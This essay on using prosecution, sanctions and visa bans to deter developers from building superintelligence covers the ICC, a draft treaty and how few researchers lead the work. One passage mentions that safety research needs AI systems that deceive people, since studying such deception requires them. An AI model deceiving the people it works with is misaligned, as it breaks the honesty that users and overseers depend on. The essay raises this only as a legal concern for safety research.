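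The threat of prison could deter even a developer who already accepts a 10 per cent chance that her work will kill her. She accepts that risk partly because she expects enormous benefits, and partly because she thinks a rival will build the system if she doesn't. Prison would deprive her of her share of the benefits, and if the ban also stopped her rivals, she could no longer justify her work by saying that they would do it anyway. The hardest person to deter would be one who sincerely believed that she had to finish before somebody more reckless did.

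The Venezuelan study also suggests leaving developers a way out. If a new law exposed them to prosecution whatever they did next, they would gain nothing by stopping. They might hurry, hoping that a finished superintelligence would protect them. A government could promise not to prosecute anyone who declared a project and shut it down before a deadline. That would let some guilty people go free, but the purpose of the law is to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

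### Fewer than 150 people?

Deterrence would be easier if very few people could lead the work. A note to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. He thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the very large computing budget that a leading model requires. If he was right, charges against 15 of them would remove at least a tenth of that group, and the others would all know someone who had been charged. The draft treaty would let an international agency interview people who had worked on restricted research and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts.

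Luan was estimating how many people he would trust with a huge budget, a smaller group than those who could do the work. A company that lost its best researchers would promote the next best and might still succeed a year or two later.

AI is weakening the argument further. AI companies already use AI in their own research, and as it takes over more of that work, a project needs fewer human experts and a developer can partly replace an arrested colleague with computing power. Smaller teams also mean fewer people who might refuse or inform the authorities. Governments would then do better to monitor chips than researchers, although Scher and colleagues warn that advances in training methods could undermine their proposed agreement too.

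For now, someone has to approve and pay for a very large training run. The people who do this are few, well known and usually rich, so they are the people a threat of prosecution is most likely to influence.

### The cost of a charge

A criminal charge can hurt someone who never stands trial. Nagin points out that people can lose their reputation, friends and income just by being arrested, and that these losses may far exceed the official penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 40 per cent chance of facing charges, and that courts convict one in 40 of those charged. Her chance of conviction is then 1 per cent, so a 20-year sentence still adds only 0.2 years to her expected penalty. But if she would find the charge itself as bad as a year in prison, it adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 years, twice as much.

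The most immediate effect would be on travel, because an indicted developer could not safely enter any country that might extradite her, even to change planes. Meng Wanzhou was arrested while changing planes in Vancouver and spent nearly three years there without a trial. Employers with offices in countries that enforced the ban would hesitate to hire an indicted developer. Banks and pension funds might withdraw because the American bill, for example, would also punish people who fund a banned system. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes, and directors who had to pay for their own defence might become more cautious.

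Some evidence suggests that charges work through other people in this way. Jo, Simmons and Park find in *Justice v. The Terminator* that ICC warrants modestly reduced killings by armed groups whose outside support was already weak. The Congolese rebel Bosco Ntaganda evaded a warrant from 2006 until 2013, when he surrendered around the time his group lost Rwanda's support. The United States and the European Union had by then cut aid to Rwanda. An AI company that depended on foreign chips and investors would be vulnerable to similar pressure, but one with a rich government behind it might not be.

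Charges can also make a defendant more popular. The ICC had accused Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto of crimes committed after Kenya's 2007 election. Dancy recounts how they campaigned against foreign interference and won the presidency and vice-presidency in 2013. A government that saw superintelligence as a national project might treat an indicted engineer as a hero.

### Secrecy, flight and other objections

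Criminalisation could lead developers to work in secret. Companies now publish some of their tests and warnings, but under a criminal ban their lawyers would tell employees not to write down anything that might prove recklessness. An engineer who reported a secret project might also be confessing to a crime. The draft treaty tries to address this by protecting informants from prosecution and dismissal, cancelling secrecy agreements that would silence them, and offering asylum to them and their families. These protections would help an engineer at a private company more than one in a guarded state laboratory, who might be unable to leave the country. To preserve safety reporting, a law could also require companies to disclose dangerous test results and punish those that hide them.

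Developers could move to a country that protected them. A few researchers could easily emigrate, but they would still need chips and a data centre. The draft treaty would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. That would slow a project abroad, unless the country already had enough chips or could make its own.

Government projects are harder to deter, because the state would have to enforce the law against itself. Jo and Simmons found that the ICC deterred governments more than rebels, but Prorok cites more recent work that found the opposite. Even if officials fear trials, a government could shield its scientists at home for decades. Inspections and agreements between governments would be more likely to stop such projects, because they put pressure on the leaders who order the work.

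Governments might also enforce a ban selectively. A president could prosecute a company that had criticised him and ignore the same work at a friendly one, or a state could charge foreign developers while licensing its own. As with universal jurisdiction, people with powerful protectors would probably escape prosecution. Independent prosecutors and clear limits on training would reduce the opportunity for abuse, but neither would make a government prosecute its own laboratory.

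The most awkward objection is that a ban could stop research meant to make AI safer. Researchers who study how AI systems deceive people, for instance, need systems that deceive, and the American bill would make it a crime to possess one. Few would risk 20 years in prison by relying on their own interpretation of an exemption. The draft treaty would let a 15-member council approve exceptions for safety evaluations by a two-thirds vote, and an office would answer researchers' questions about what was legal. This is better than leaving them to guess, but a scientist with a new idea might wait months for ten governments to agree. A national licensing office with a short deadline for replies would suit ordinary safety research better.

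### Sanctions and visa bans

Governments can also pressure developers without going to court. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the standard ways to enforce their agreement, and the draft treaty says states should normally try such measures before using force.

| | Prosecution | Financial sanctions | Visa ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court | Usually ministers or officials | Usually ministers or officials |
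| Proof required | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or a similar standard | Much less, though courts may review the evidence | Often very little |
| Usual speed | Years | Days or weeks after the decision | Days or weeks after the decision |
| Must the state have the person in custody? | Usually | No | No |
| Main effect | Prison | Frozen assets and lost business | No entry to the country |

The strongest argument for sanctions is that they can be imposed quickly. A training run may take only months, whereas Meng's extradition case lasted nearly three years and ended without a ruling. Officials can also lift sanctions as soon as a developer stops, and this kind of way out seems to have mattered in Venezuela. A prosecutor can drop charges when a developer stops too, but that would look more like letting someone escape justice.

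The low standard of proof makes mistakes and abuse more likely. The United States imposed its sanctions on the ICC, for example, without proving in court that anyone there had committed a crime. A government could use the same power against a foreign AI company because it was a commercial rival. The effect of sanctions also depends on the economic strength of the country imposing them. The United States can do great damage to a foreign company that needs dollars, but a small country could do little to an American one unless it controlled something the company had to buy.

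A visa ban is milder than prosecution, and might hardly affect a developer who is happy at home. It could even help a secret project keep its staff, because an engineer who wanted to leave and tell the authorities what she knew would need a country that would let her in.
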